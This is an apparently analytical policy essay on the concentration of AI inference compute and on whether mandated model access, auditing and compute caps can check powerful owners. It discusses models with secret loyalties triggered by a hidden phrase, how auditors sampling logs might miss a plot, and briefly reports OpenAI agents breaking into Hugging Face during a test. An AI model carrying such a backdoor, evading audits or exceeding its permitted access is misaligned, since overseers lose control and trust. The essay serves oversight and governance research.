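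His forecast also depends on a large jump in the two laboratories' share of new compute in 2028, because two buyers can't end up with most of the world's chips if they take half or less of each year's supply. Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, for a total of about 200. If the two laboratories started 2026 with 4 gigawatts between them and took 30%, 45% and then 75% of the additions, they would have 88 gigawatts, or 44% of the total. Newer chips do more work per watt, which favours whoever bought most recently. If each year's chips are twice as efficient as the last, those 88 gigawatts would supply about 61% of the world's computing power. If the two took only half of the 2028 additions, they would have about 45% of that computing power.

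Patel says several things could stop the laboratories from taking so much capacity. Google, Meta or Amazon might refuse to sell them that much, and the price would have to rise to between $25 million and $50 million a megawatt. Governments might also keep the laboratories from releasing their best models, which would reduce their earnings per chip and therefore how much they can bid.

Epoch AI uses a cruder method and gets a slightly later date. If the two companies have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples, they would pass half in a little over three years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a "naïve illustration" and doubts that such growth can continue without a dramatic change in the economy, because spending on AI chips and data centers is already close to $1 trillion a year.

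Forecasts based on the companies' own plans are lower than Patel's. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, whereas Patel's shares imply about 18 gigawatts for each laboratory by the end of that year. 22V Research (2026) added up Anthropic's announced deals and expects the company to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade. If OpenAI also reached that size, the two would have around 60 gigawatts. That is about a fifth of what Patel expects the world to have at the end of 2029, and well short of a majority. 22V Research's figure is closer to a minimum than a best guess, because the companies will probably sign more deals before then.

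Patel expects China to have 30 gigawatts or less in 2028. He thinks it could add 50 more in 2029, but the added 50 might do only as much work as 20 gigawatts of American chips. He agreed with his interviewer that one American laboratory might have more effective compute in 2028 than all of China in 2029, provided that nothing slowed the American laboratories down. China would then have far fewer of the "virtual employees" in Heim's national argument, even if its models were as good. Patel thinks the difference in compute matters little to the quality of Chinese models for now, because even Anthropic's largest training run used less than 200 megawatts at a time.

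### Owning, renting, operating and directing

A lawyer who asks Claude to review a contract may be using chips in Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis. Anthropic rents the chips and operates the model, while the lawyer tells the running copy of the model what to do. Different parties can control the building, the chips, the model and the copy, or one party can control several of them. Google controls the first three when it runs its Gemini models for a customer. Someone who runs Muse Glimmer on a laptop controls all four, but has very little compute.

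The owner of a data center can raise the rent or end the lease. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor. The two companies compete directly, so if SpaceX took back Colossus 1 when the contract allowed, it could move the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s from a rival to its own AI lab.

Most owners have less freedom than SpaceX to decide how their compute is used. Patel explains that a typical cloud company finds a customer before it builds, then borrows against the customer's promise to pay. The company cannot easily change the terms afterwards, and it still owes the money if the customer leaves. Meta and SpaceX can pay for data centers without a customer, so they can wait to see whether using the compute themselves or selling it will bring in more.

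Companies that rent compute have some power too. Anthropic has spread its compute across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, which Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says gives it more room for error than a smaller laboratory has. OpenAI was more dependent on one supplier. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which also owned part of the company. But if Microsoft had cut OpenAI off, it would have lost a very large customer and damaged its own investment. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centers, which would leave it dependent on fewer suppliers.

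A developer doesn't always operate its own model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Claude for their cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic earns money from those chips but may not be able to move them to its own research. A law requiring several independent hosts for each model would extend this arrangement and make it harder for a developer to cut off all its users at once.

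### Rationing by price and by order

Whoever operates a model decides how much of it each user gets. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (2026), James O'Malley, a British writer who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT, complains that it stops answering him for hours or even days once he has used up his allowance. For $100 a month he could have five times as many tokens, at the same price per token. At that rate, a person's share of the model is proportional to what they can spend, so differences in wealth become differences in the number of copies that people can run.

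O'Malley worries about a future in which everyone needs AI agents to manage their money or argue with the government over their benefits, and the poor can't afford enough of them. This would affect people's power as well as their welfare, since a tenant in a dispute with a large landlord is worse off if the landlord can afford a thousand times as much inference compute.

Operators also sell priority. According to Patel, OpenAI gave the trading firm Jane Street, a sponsor of the podcast, an exclusive contract for the fastest version of GPT-5.6. A competitor with ordinary access could use the same model but would get its answers later, when the trading opportunity may be gone. When capacity runs short, Anthropic decides which customers wait. As Morningstar points out, it has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive compute.

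Published weights reduce an operator's power over its users, because a user who dislikes its prices or rules can take the model to another operator. If both operators rent chips from the same owner, that owner keeps its power.

A government can intervene without owning or renting compute. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, so for 19 days its customers could not use them, whatever they had paid. The order did not take away anyone's chips. Customers could still run older models or those of other companies, and anyone with published weights was unaffected. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode and also reports that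 OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An order of this kind may also treat a company's staff differently from its customers. Patel said Anthropic had reported that it had to cut off foreign employees' access to its Mythos model for a time. If that was part of the same order, the company's American staff could keep using a model that everyone outside the company had lost.

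Foreign customers are the most exposed to an order restricting access to models, since they have no vote in the country that issues it. The *Compute Forecast* in Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's future in AI, suggests that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to restrict a continent's access to models if it owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. Owning that share would give Europe bargaining power, but not the models themselves.

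### Whether hosts can keep their machines for themselves

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks these facts are compatible with widely shared control. In *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, he distinguishes between concentration in AI development, in the services that run AI, and in control over what AI does. A few companies could develop all the best models and license them to many hosts. Or a few hosts could run all the models while billions of users decide what to do with them. Barnett saw development becoming concentrated and services consolidating, but he thought control was still fairly diffuse.

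One reader replied that users' control depends on who controls development and services. If a few companies control either one, "they can easily cut off access during takeoff" (a period of very rapid AI progress), and the reader expected them to do so.

Barnett answered with the example of Amazon's cloud business. Amazon has the final say over its servers in a conflict, but it depends on its customers' money, so it cannot feasibly keep all the servers for itself. In practice, it lets customers run more or less what they like. Contracts and law could strengthen the customers' position, much as people control the money in their bank accounts even though the bank holds it. He admitted that control might be more concentrated than it looked, and that a government could always nationalise AI.

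A host needs customers, as Barnett argues, but it can gain a large advantage without using all its chips itself. If a company has ten times its rival's compute and sells 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still twice what the rival has. So it matters how much compute the largest holders can keep for their own use while still paying their bills.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that AI developers can keep much of their compute for their own use. In 2025, the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and about $2.7 billion, roughly 40% of the total, on inference for customers, according to Epoch AI. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's compute spending went to serving customers in the first half of 2026. Its revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic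 Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

So less than $3 billion of compute brought in more than $16 billion, or over five dollars for each dollar spent. At that rate, Anthropic could have covered its entire compute bill by selling less than a fifth of its compute, though it also has staff and other costs. Its customers' money therefore pays for the chips it keeps for itself.

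Much research compute goes to experiments and training runs rather than internal use of finished models, although training now involves a lot of inference too, as models make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. If Anthropic's leaders wanted millions of copies of a model to work on something else, such as a political campaign, they would have to interrupt the company's research. They would not have to disconnect any customers, so the fear of losing customers would do little to stop them.

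### The evidence for a shift toward research

Patel believes that OpenAI and Anthropic will devote a shrinking share of their compute to customers. As each megawatt earns more, they need fewer megawatts to bring in the same revenue, and he expects their executives and boards to use the rest to build better AI instead of paying dividends. He thinks Anthropic had already begun to do this by the summer of 2026. It was adding more compute each month, but its revenue was growing by less than before, so he concluded that more of the new chips must be going to research.

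That is weak evidence by itself, because revenue can slow for other reasons. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' disappointment with some of its models and to a strong competitor from OpenAI. The filing's figures are better evidence for Patel's argument. The share of Anthropic's compute that serves customers appears to have fallen from about 40% in 2025 to under a third in early 2026, though the two estimates use different methods.

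OpenAI moved in the opposite direction a year earlier. Epoch AI found that research used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 but only about half in 2025. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) says inference has grown from a third of the industry's AI compute in 2023 to about two-thirds. This doesn't necessarily contradict Patel, since the industry includes many companies that only run models, and he was talking about two laboratories that also develop them. But the shift toward research is so far clearest at one company, over about 18 months.

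Shareholders might resist a laboratory's decision to keep more of its compute for itself. Patel's interviewer imagined a laboratory with 20 gigawatts that raised the share for training from 60% to 70%. If each gigawatt could bring in $100 billion a year, the laboratory would give up $200 billion in annual sales. At Anthropic, however, outside shareholders may have little say. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as leaving the founders largely in charge indefinitely, through a special class of share. He also says the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company with that plan has a strong reason to keep its chips for itself.

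Barnett's argument works better for companies that only rent out chips. CoreWeave has no leading laboratory of its own, and most of Oracle's AI chips serve cloud customers. If either kept its chips for its own use, it would lose the rental income it needs to pay for them. Google is in between, with about half of its AI compute in its cloud business.

Meta is the clearest case of a company that has a great deal of inference compute and does not need to sell any of it. At the end of 2025, it had no cloud customers and used about a tenth of the world's AI compute for its own models and for the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Advertisers paid for this compute. Users influence the results through their clicks, but Meta decides what the systems are optimized for.

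### What it would cost to cut users off

The reader who replied to Barnett cited no case of a host disconnecting its customers to free up chips, but it is easy to estimate what doing so would cost Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a month without customers would cost it about $5.6 billion in sales. It had $131 billion on hand, so it could survive a short interruption, even though many customers would leave for good and some would sue. It could not go without customers for years, because it has promised its suppliers roughly $800 billion for compute.

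Dependence on customers limits how long a host can keep all its compute for itself. This protects against a company that wants to dominate an economy over a decade, but only weakly against one that needs all its chips for three weeks. Barnett's critic was thinking of a short period when AI might be improving very fast and a few weeks' lead could be decisive.

A host can also cut customers' access less visibly, by shrinking allowances, raising prices or slowing down its cheaper plans. Customers may be unable to tell whether the host is short of chips or wants them for its own projects. Anthropic cut quotas at busy times in 2026, and nothing suggests a sinister motive. But a company that wanted another tenth of its capacity for a secret project could get it in the same way.

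A laboratory can also keep its newest model to itself. Patel expects that in a period of rapid progress a laboratory might use a model internally for six months before selling it, both for safety and to stay ahead of competitors. His interviewer worried that a government could make this worse by delaying public releases while the laboratory kept using the model to improve its successor. Mandated access could shorten the delay if it applied from the day the laboratory began using the model, but the laboratory would still decide how many of its chips to keep for its own use.

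### After the fall in AI shares

AI companies' share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their data centers, whether AI would earn enough to pay for them, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction.

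A fall in share prices leaves existing chips with their current owners but makes it harder to raise money for new ones. Patel's firm expects companies to spend about $11 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2024 to 2029, around $5 trillion of it borrowed. If lenders pull back, OpenAI and Anthropic may be unable to buy as much compute as he predicts. They might cancel orders, and cloud companies with empty data centers would have to rent them out more cheaply. People with little money could then run more copies of models with published weights than before.

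Ownership could become more concentrated even if rents fell. Small cloud companies that borrowed against a customer's promise to pay would struggle to repay their loans if that customer stopped paying, and their lenders could end up with the chips. The most likely buyers would be companies with plenty of cash or a profitable business outside AI, such as the hyperscalers. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares this to the collapse of the railroads and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A slowdown in construction would help the same companies, because their existing data centers would be harder to match.

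## What mandated model access checks on its own

Mandated access could change a good deal even though it would not redistribute chips. A developer that keeps its best model to itself has both a better model and more chips than others, and access would remove the model advantage.

Ord's rule of thumb gives a rough idea of how much access to the better model matters. Under this rule, a tenfold increase in inference is worth as much as increasing pre-training by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five. Suppose a developer has a thousand times its rival's inference compute and a model with a hundred times as much pre-training. The rival would need 10^(2/0.7), or about 720, times as much inference on each task just to make up for its weaker model. Its total disadvantage is therefore about 720,000 to one. Access to the developer's model would reduce this to a thousand to one.

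A rival gains even more from mandated access when extra inference has stopped helping its own weaker model. If the better model solves a problem once in ten attempts, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one success. A weaker model that succeeds once in a million attempts needs about 2.3 million for the same chance, and more chips don't help a model that can never solve the problem. So access matters most to people who need one very good answer, such as a legislator who wants to know whether an emergency law contains a loophole.

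Access also helps outsiders find out what the best models can do. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called a speedup of more than two plausible. METR, which was allowed to read the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

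METR needed documents and competent readers for this, but hardly any chips. The same was true in May, when METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous report on the subject did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that a staff survey had too small a sample.

When a legislature tests a model directly, a small budget can make the model look weaker than it is. In AISI's hacking tests, leading models reliably completed tasks of about 2 hours under the lower token limit and 14 hours under the higher one, so a legislature that used the lower limit would have underestimated what a compute-rich owner was getting. Avoiding that mistake is cheap, at about $10 an attempt. Learning what ten thousand agents can do together costs much more, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run cost millions of dollars. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it would have to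 give up other work to pay for a few such runs.

### An auditor with a thousandth of the compute

Suppose a developer runs a million copies of its model and an auditor runs a thousand copies of the same model. The developer has its copies look for flaws in the software an army uses to control its drones. Finding one flaw takes 10,000 hours of a copy's time, so the developer finds 100 flaws an hour.

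If the developer has to report each flaw, the auditor can confirm it by trying the attack on a test system. When each test takes one copy one hour, the auditor can keep up with the developer using 100 of its copies, leaving 900 for other work. An auditor with a thousandth of the developer's compute can check every reported flaw as long as checking a flaw takes no more than a thousandth of the compute needed to find it, and in this example it takes a ten-thousandth.

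If the developer keeps its discoveries secret, the auditor has to look for the flaws itself. Its thousand copies find one every ten hours, and in that time the developer finds a thousand. The army can repair the one flaw the auditor reports, but the developer can still use nearly all of the flaws it found.

The auditor has the same model in both cases, but in the second it lacks the developer's list. A right to use the model is therefore much less useful without a right to see the developer's records. Forethought recommends both. It wants AI companies to log how their own staff use AI, and to tell trusted outsiders who is using it, for what purpose and with how much compute.

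An auditor with a thousand copies of a model can read only part of what a million copies write. But reading takes less chip time than writing, because a model can process many tokens of existing text in one pass through its weights. If reading the record of a task takes a tenth of the chip time needed to do the task, the auditor can read 1% of the records. The table gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one record from an illegal plan.

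| Tasks the plan requires | Auditor reads 0.1% of records | Auditor reads 1% | Auditor reads 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

An owner that uses its lead in compute for something illegal leaves more records to sample, so large plans are the easiest to catch. A small plan, such as a single order to alter the next model's training, will probably go undetected.

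The auditor also has to recognise evidence of a plot in the records it reads. Forethought points out that preparations for a coup can look like ordinary lobbying, and that a pattern may appear only across many sessions. If the auditor needs two records from the same plan to notice it, its chance of catching a plan with 100 tasks falls from 63% to 26% at best. If the developer's copies complete a million tasks a day, a 1% sample contains 10,000 records, and a model that wrongly flags 1% of innocent records will produce about 100 false alarms a day for the auditor's staff to investigate.

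A secret loyalty is a concealed tendency, trained into a model, to serve one person's interests. This kind of wrongdoing is easier to hide than to find. For example, an executive might train a model to obey anyone who uses a certain phrase. The executive knows the phrase, but the auditor may have to search through a billion possible phrases. If each copy of the model can test 1,000 phrases an hour, the auditor's thousand copies need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to test them all. The developer, which is the party under suspicion, could test them all in an hour with its million copies.

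Forethought would give auditors the model's internals, its training data, and ideally the training code with a history of every change. An auditor who can see the training data may find the examples that taught the model the phrase, without having to guess it. Forethought also suggests that the developer compute a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store it in several safe places. The computation needs few resources and, at a gigabyte a second, would take about eight minutes for Kimi K2.6. Anyone with the weights can later recompute the fingerprint to check whether somebody has altered them, but this cannot show that the model was honest to begin with.

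If the developer's model has a secret loyalty, an auditor who uses the same model to audit it has a further problem, because the auditor's thousand copies would share the loyalty of the developer's million and might overlook the evidence. A careful auditor would want a second model from another company. Forethought similarly warns against putting all advanced AI development into a single project, because competing developers' systems can monitor one another.

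### Weapons, hacking, AI research and strategy

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not want developers to share every capability with everyone, and they recommend little sharing of AI that can develop weapons. Under their proposal, several government bodies from both the executive and the legislature would supervise the development and use of this AI, and private companies would not do such research without those bodies' involvement.

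Supervisors can do their job without being able to design a better drone than the company, as long as they notice that it is designing drones and have the authority to stop it. A drone army also needs factories, which inspectors can visit, and Forethought proposes that they watch any factory that could quickly switch to making weapons. Access to the model adds little to this. The main danger is speed. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company's AI invents years' worth of new technology in months, and its robots build a large industrial base. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small armed drones. By then it would be too late for an inspector to intervene, even one who fully understood the technology and the company's plans.

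Hacking capabilities would go first to people who secure critical systems, especially at AI companies and in the armed forces, and then to others. Several parties would watch these defenders in case one of them exploited flaws instead of fixing them. A defender with a month's head start but a thousandth of the owner's compute can do only as much searching in that month as the owner can do in 43 minutes.

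Giving defenders model access but little compute does more to prevent widespread hacking than to stop one determined attack. Each defender has only one network to protect, so an owner with a thousand times as much compute loses that advantage if it attacks a thousand networks at once. It keeps the full advantage if it puts everything into one target, such as a military command system. That target's defender can rely on access alone only if it has the resources to find and repair nearly every flaw, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

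Mandated access would give AI that does AI research to the company's employees, auditors and public bodies such as AI safety institutes, to keep anyone from building a secret loyalty into an AI that is too sophisticated for others to detect. A small auditor with a current model and good records might be able to detect secret loyalties, but it would have to audit each new model and could not stop the company from improving its AI faster than everyone else. Forethought suggests requiring approval from more people and closer review for research that uses a lot of compute. Unlike access to the company's models, these requirements would slow the company down.

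The last group covers strategy, persuasion, forecasting and the work of lawyers, officials and campaign managers. Forethought favours making these capabilities public wherever possible, since it expects most of them to be beneficial. If a developer does not make them public, "trusted actors" should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. These actors could include the company's board, many of its employees, regulators, legislators from several parties, friendly foreign governments, journalists and academics. If the developer will not share a capability even with them, they should at least be able to monitor its use.

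The effect of mandated access depends on whether "the same level" includes compute. If it does, and a president runs a million copies, each of the 535 members of Congress would be entitled to a million as well, and few countries could supply that many. If it means only the same model, a senator with ten copies could still ask what the president stands to gain from an odd series of appointments, and might get as good an answer as the president's own advisers would. Ten copies can also read a 200-page decree quickly, no matter how many copies helped to draft it.

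People with model access but little compute can't answer a campaign that writes a different message to every voter, or find the one dangerous clause in a thousand new regulations before they take effect. Their access helps them expose a clever plan, but it helps much less against volume, so the same appendix recommends rules against misuse where compute is highly concentrated.

### Paid access, released weights and reserved access

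A law could require developers to sell access to everyone at a published price. This would reach the most people, and nobody would have to decide who counts as trusted. But customers would depend on the developer to keep serving them, and an investigator examining the company through its own service would be sending every question to the company's servers. Buyers would also be unequal, because those who spend more on longer reasoning can get better answers. Ord quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the President drinks the same Coca-Cola as everyone else. Chatbots used to be like that, when a dollar a day bought everyone the same quality.

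Releasing the weights solves the problems of dependence and privacy, because the developer cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded or see what they do with it. Researchers can also examine the model's internals and repeat one another's tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said reproducing a test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

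Ord argues that released weights lose much of their value when each use needs heavy inference. If a model's ability comes from pre-training, the developer has already paid for it and everyone who downloads the model benefits. If the model has to reason at length to do as well, users pay for that reasoning on every task. Suppose examining a document costs one cent with the first kind of model and a dollar with the second. A newspaper with $500 a month could examine 50,000 documents with the first but only 500 with the second. A government with $50 million a month could still examine 50 million with the second.

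Ord applies the same reasoning to theft. A thief who wanted to use a stolen model on the scale of today's leading ones would spend far more on running it than the developer had spent on training it. High running costs therefore limit the harm criminals can do with released weights, but they also make the weights less useful to journalists and opposition parties.

He was describing a future in which pre-training stayed near the level of GPT-4 and developers improved their models mainly by letting them reason longer during use. He also considered a future in which a developer uses long reasoning during training, then trains a new model to reach the same answers without it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, improved in this way. The weights then contain the benefit, and anyone who downloads them gets it without having to run the long reasoning. Developers now do some of both. Released weights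 can therefore be very useful to someone with few chips and a routine task, but much less useful for problems on which even the newest models need tens of millions of tokens.

A third design reserves deeper access for auditors, legislators and rival developers. It can cover training data, internal records and models that nobody outside the company can buy or download. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally. Its example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development than the stage outside testers usually examine.

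Auditors have expertise but few chips, and legislators can compel a company to change but usually have little expertise. Only rivals could search a model for hidden loyalties almost as widely as its developer could. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI, so it could have searched OpenAI's models seriously. But it would also have learned OpenAI's secrets, and a few large companies that inspect one another might come to prefer lenient inspections.

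### Arrangements in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic began in October with six METR employees. According to EconoTimes, they have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls within those categories.

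EconoTimes' account does not mention a compute allowance. METR's staff may have plenty of compute if they can use the tools as freely as Anthropic's employees do. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Without that information, outsiders cannot know whether METR has a hundredth or a millionth of the company's compute.

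The first assessment under these terms came out in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still describe what was missing. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers advance faster.

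*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review, had much weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, probably because evaluators who see less have fewer secrets to reveal. Deeper access may therefore lead to better-founded conclusions that the public has to take on trust.

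OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise but was glad that OpenAI was voluntarily letting credible evaluators in at all.

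Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has published the terms of its access to OpenAI's models in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can test a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and pays for the compute, but the terms give no amount. Transluce takes no other payment. It can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about internal models, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

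Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promised the "tools and compute needed" for independent testing. It didn't specify an amount, so the two sides could easily disagree about what is needed, though so far they have disagreed about access. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo considers the terms too narrow for a credible assessment, even with computing resources included.

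According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, a US executive order in June also called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much compute the government's testers would have. The 30-day period is also tied to the release date, and by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months.

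OpenAI's four evaluators are mostly looking for models that misbehave. Apollo is examining whether models work against their developer's intentions, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and Goodfire studies what happens inside the models. This work is valuable, but it could miss a model that helps an executive rig an election, because the model may be doing exactly what the executive told it to do. To catch that, evaluators would need to see who inside the company uses the most compute and what they use it for.

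### When access is enough

Access alone is a check on the owner's power when the outsiders' task is small enough for their compute and somebody can act on what they find. A regional hospital with one network and the staff to repair it may be able to defend itself against an owner that is attacking thousands of other targets. A court with a few copies of the best model can find the flaw in a decree and strike the decree down, provided officials still obey the court. In such cases, the outsiders need the owner's best model as soon as the owner starts using it, and enough tokens to get its best answer.

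Mandated model access is a partial check when outsiders have to sample the owner's records or search for what the owner has hidden. An executive who knows that auditors read 1% of the logs can't safely run a plot with a thousand steps, but may risk one with ten. Outsiders are more likely to catch a plot if rivals with large data centers join the search, or if employees can report wrongdoing without losing their jobs. They are less likely to catch it in time if it takes three weeks and the evaluators publish every four months.

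Mandated access does not check an owner that can ignore exposure, as a head of state might once machines have replaced the soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. It also does not stop an advantage that is open and legal. A company that uses the same model as its competitors but runs ten thousand times as many experiments can show auditors everything and still get the patents.

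## Proposals to limit, divide or share inference compute

Access to models does not remove an advantage in compute that is open and legal, so some critics want rules about compute itself. Governments already regulate AI by compute, but they count only training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and imposes extra duties on its developer. Those duties are the same whether the developer runs ten copies or ten million. *Beyond Training* compared the Act with Britain's non-statutory code and a since-revoked US executive order that had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. None of the three attached any obligation to inference.

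Newer proposals have the same gap. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had asked Congress to require independent safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The requirement would apply to companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds cover large companies but don't limit how they use their chips. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define frontier models by what they can do and require developers to give the federal government access to them. That definition doesn't depend on how many copies of a model are running either.

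A training threshold can miss a very capable model. In Ord's example, extra inference raises a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to the level of one trained with 10²⁷, but the model would still fall below the European threshold. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which would be a better guide to how good a model's answers can be. But a hundredfold increase in inference adds only two to the logarithm, before weighting, so the owner of a million chips would get a score similar to that of the owner of ten thousand.

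Ord doubts that including inference would fix the thresholds, because they are meant to identify dangerous models and would then have to identify dangerous uses, which is harder. Rules aimed at unequal power would still have to address use, because everyone has the same model and only the scale of use differs. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want governments to supplement rules about models with rules for the companies that provide them and the cloud companies that run them. They concede that some of the practical, legal and technical obstacles may be insurmountable.

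### Caps on what an owner may run

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting the total computation behind any model's output, including training, to 10²⁷ operations, and the rate at which an AI system runs to 10²⁰ operations a second. The limits are meant to prevent superintelligence and would do little to equalise power. In the earlier worked example, one copy needed 10¹³ operations a second, so a single system could run ten million copies within the rate limit. An owner could also run several systems side by side. At peak speed, the chips Anthropic used at the end of 2025 could have run about twelve systems at this limit.

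A cap meant to limit power would apply to the compute's owner, and especially to internal use. Zuckerberg's promise to reserve most compute for people's own goals is close to such a cap, but, as Goodman objects, it relies on trust. A legislature could make it a rule that no company may use more than, say, 20% of its inference compute for its own purposes.

Capping internal use at a percentage of each company's compute helps customers more than rivals. If one company can run a million copies of a model and another can run 100,000, a 20% cap leaves them with 200,000 and 20,000 for internal use, which is still ten to one. The larger company can also raise its own allowance by building more data centers and selling four-fifths of the new capacity. A fixed cap of 20,000 copies would give the two companies equal internal capacity, but the larger one would have to sell 98% of its capacity and would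 have less reason to build more.

Either kind of cap needs a definition of internal use. More than two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to uses other than serving customers, mainly research and training. A 20% cap that covered research would shut down much of that work, but exempting research would leave AI research uncapped, and an early lead there can compound. Companies could also rent compute cheaply to a subsidiary or a friendly political campaign and count it as a customer.

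Even a strict cap on research compute might not hold back the leader. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past improvements in AI methods developers could have made under caps on the operations they used in a given period or on the hardware they owned, such as a limit of five H100s. It concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such improvements dramatically, and that doubling a cap would make little difference. But past improvements are a weak guide to how a cap would affect a company whose discoveries come from running a million AI researchers at once.

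### Sign-off rules and published accounts

Forethought suggests extra approvals and closer review for compute-intensive AI research. These would make large projects harder to start but would not limit the total compute used. AI models could help enforce the approvals by refusing to assist with research that has both harmless and dangerous uses until several people have approved it.

Suppose a company requires three signatures for any project that uses more than 10,000 chips. An executive could split a 50,000-chip project into ten smaller ones, so the company would have to count projects with the same purpose together. The signatures would also provide little protection if all three people reported to that executive. Forethought therefore recommends strong, independent boards, and separate human teams in charge of different stages of development even after AI does the work. It also wants contracts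 between companies and governments to let either side veto especially dangerous projects.

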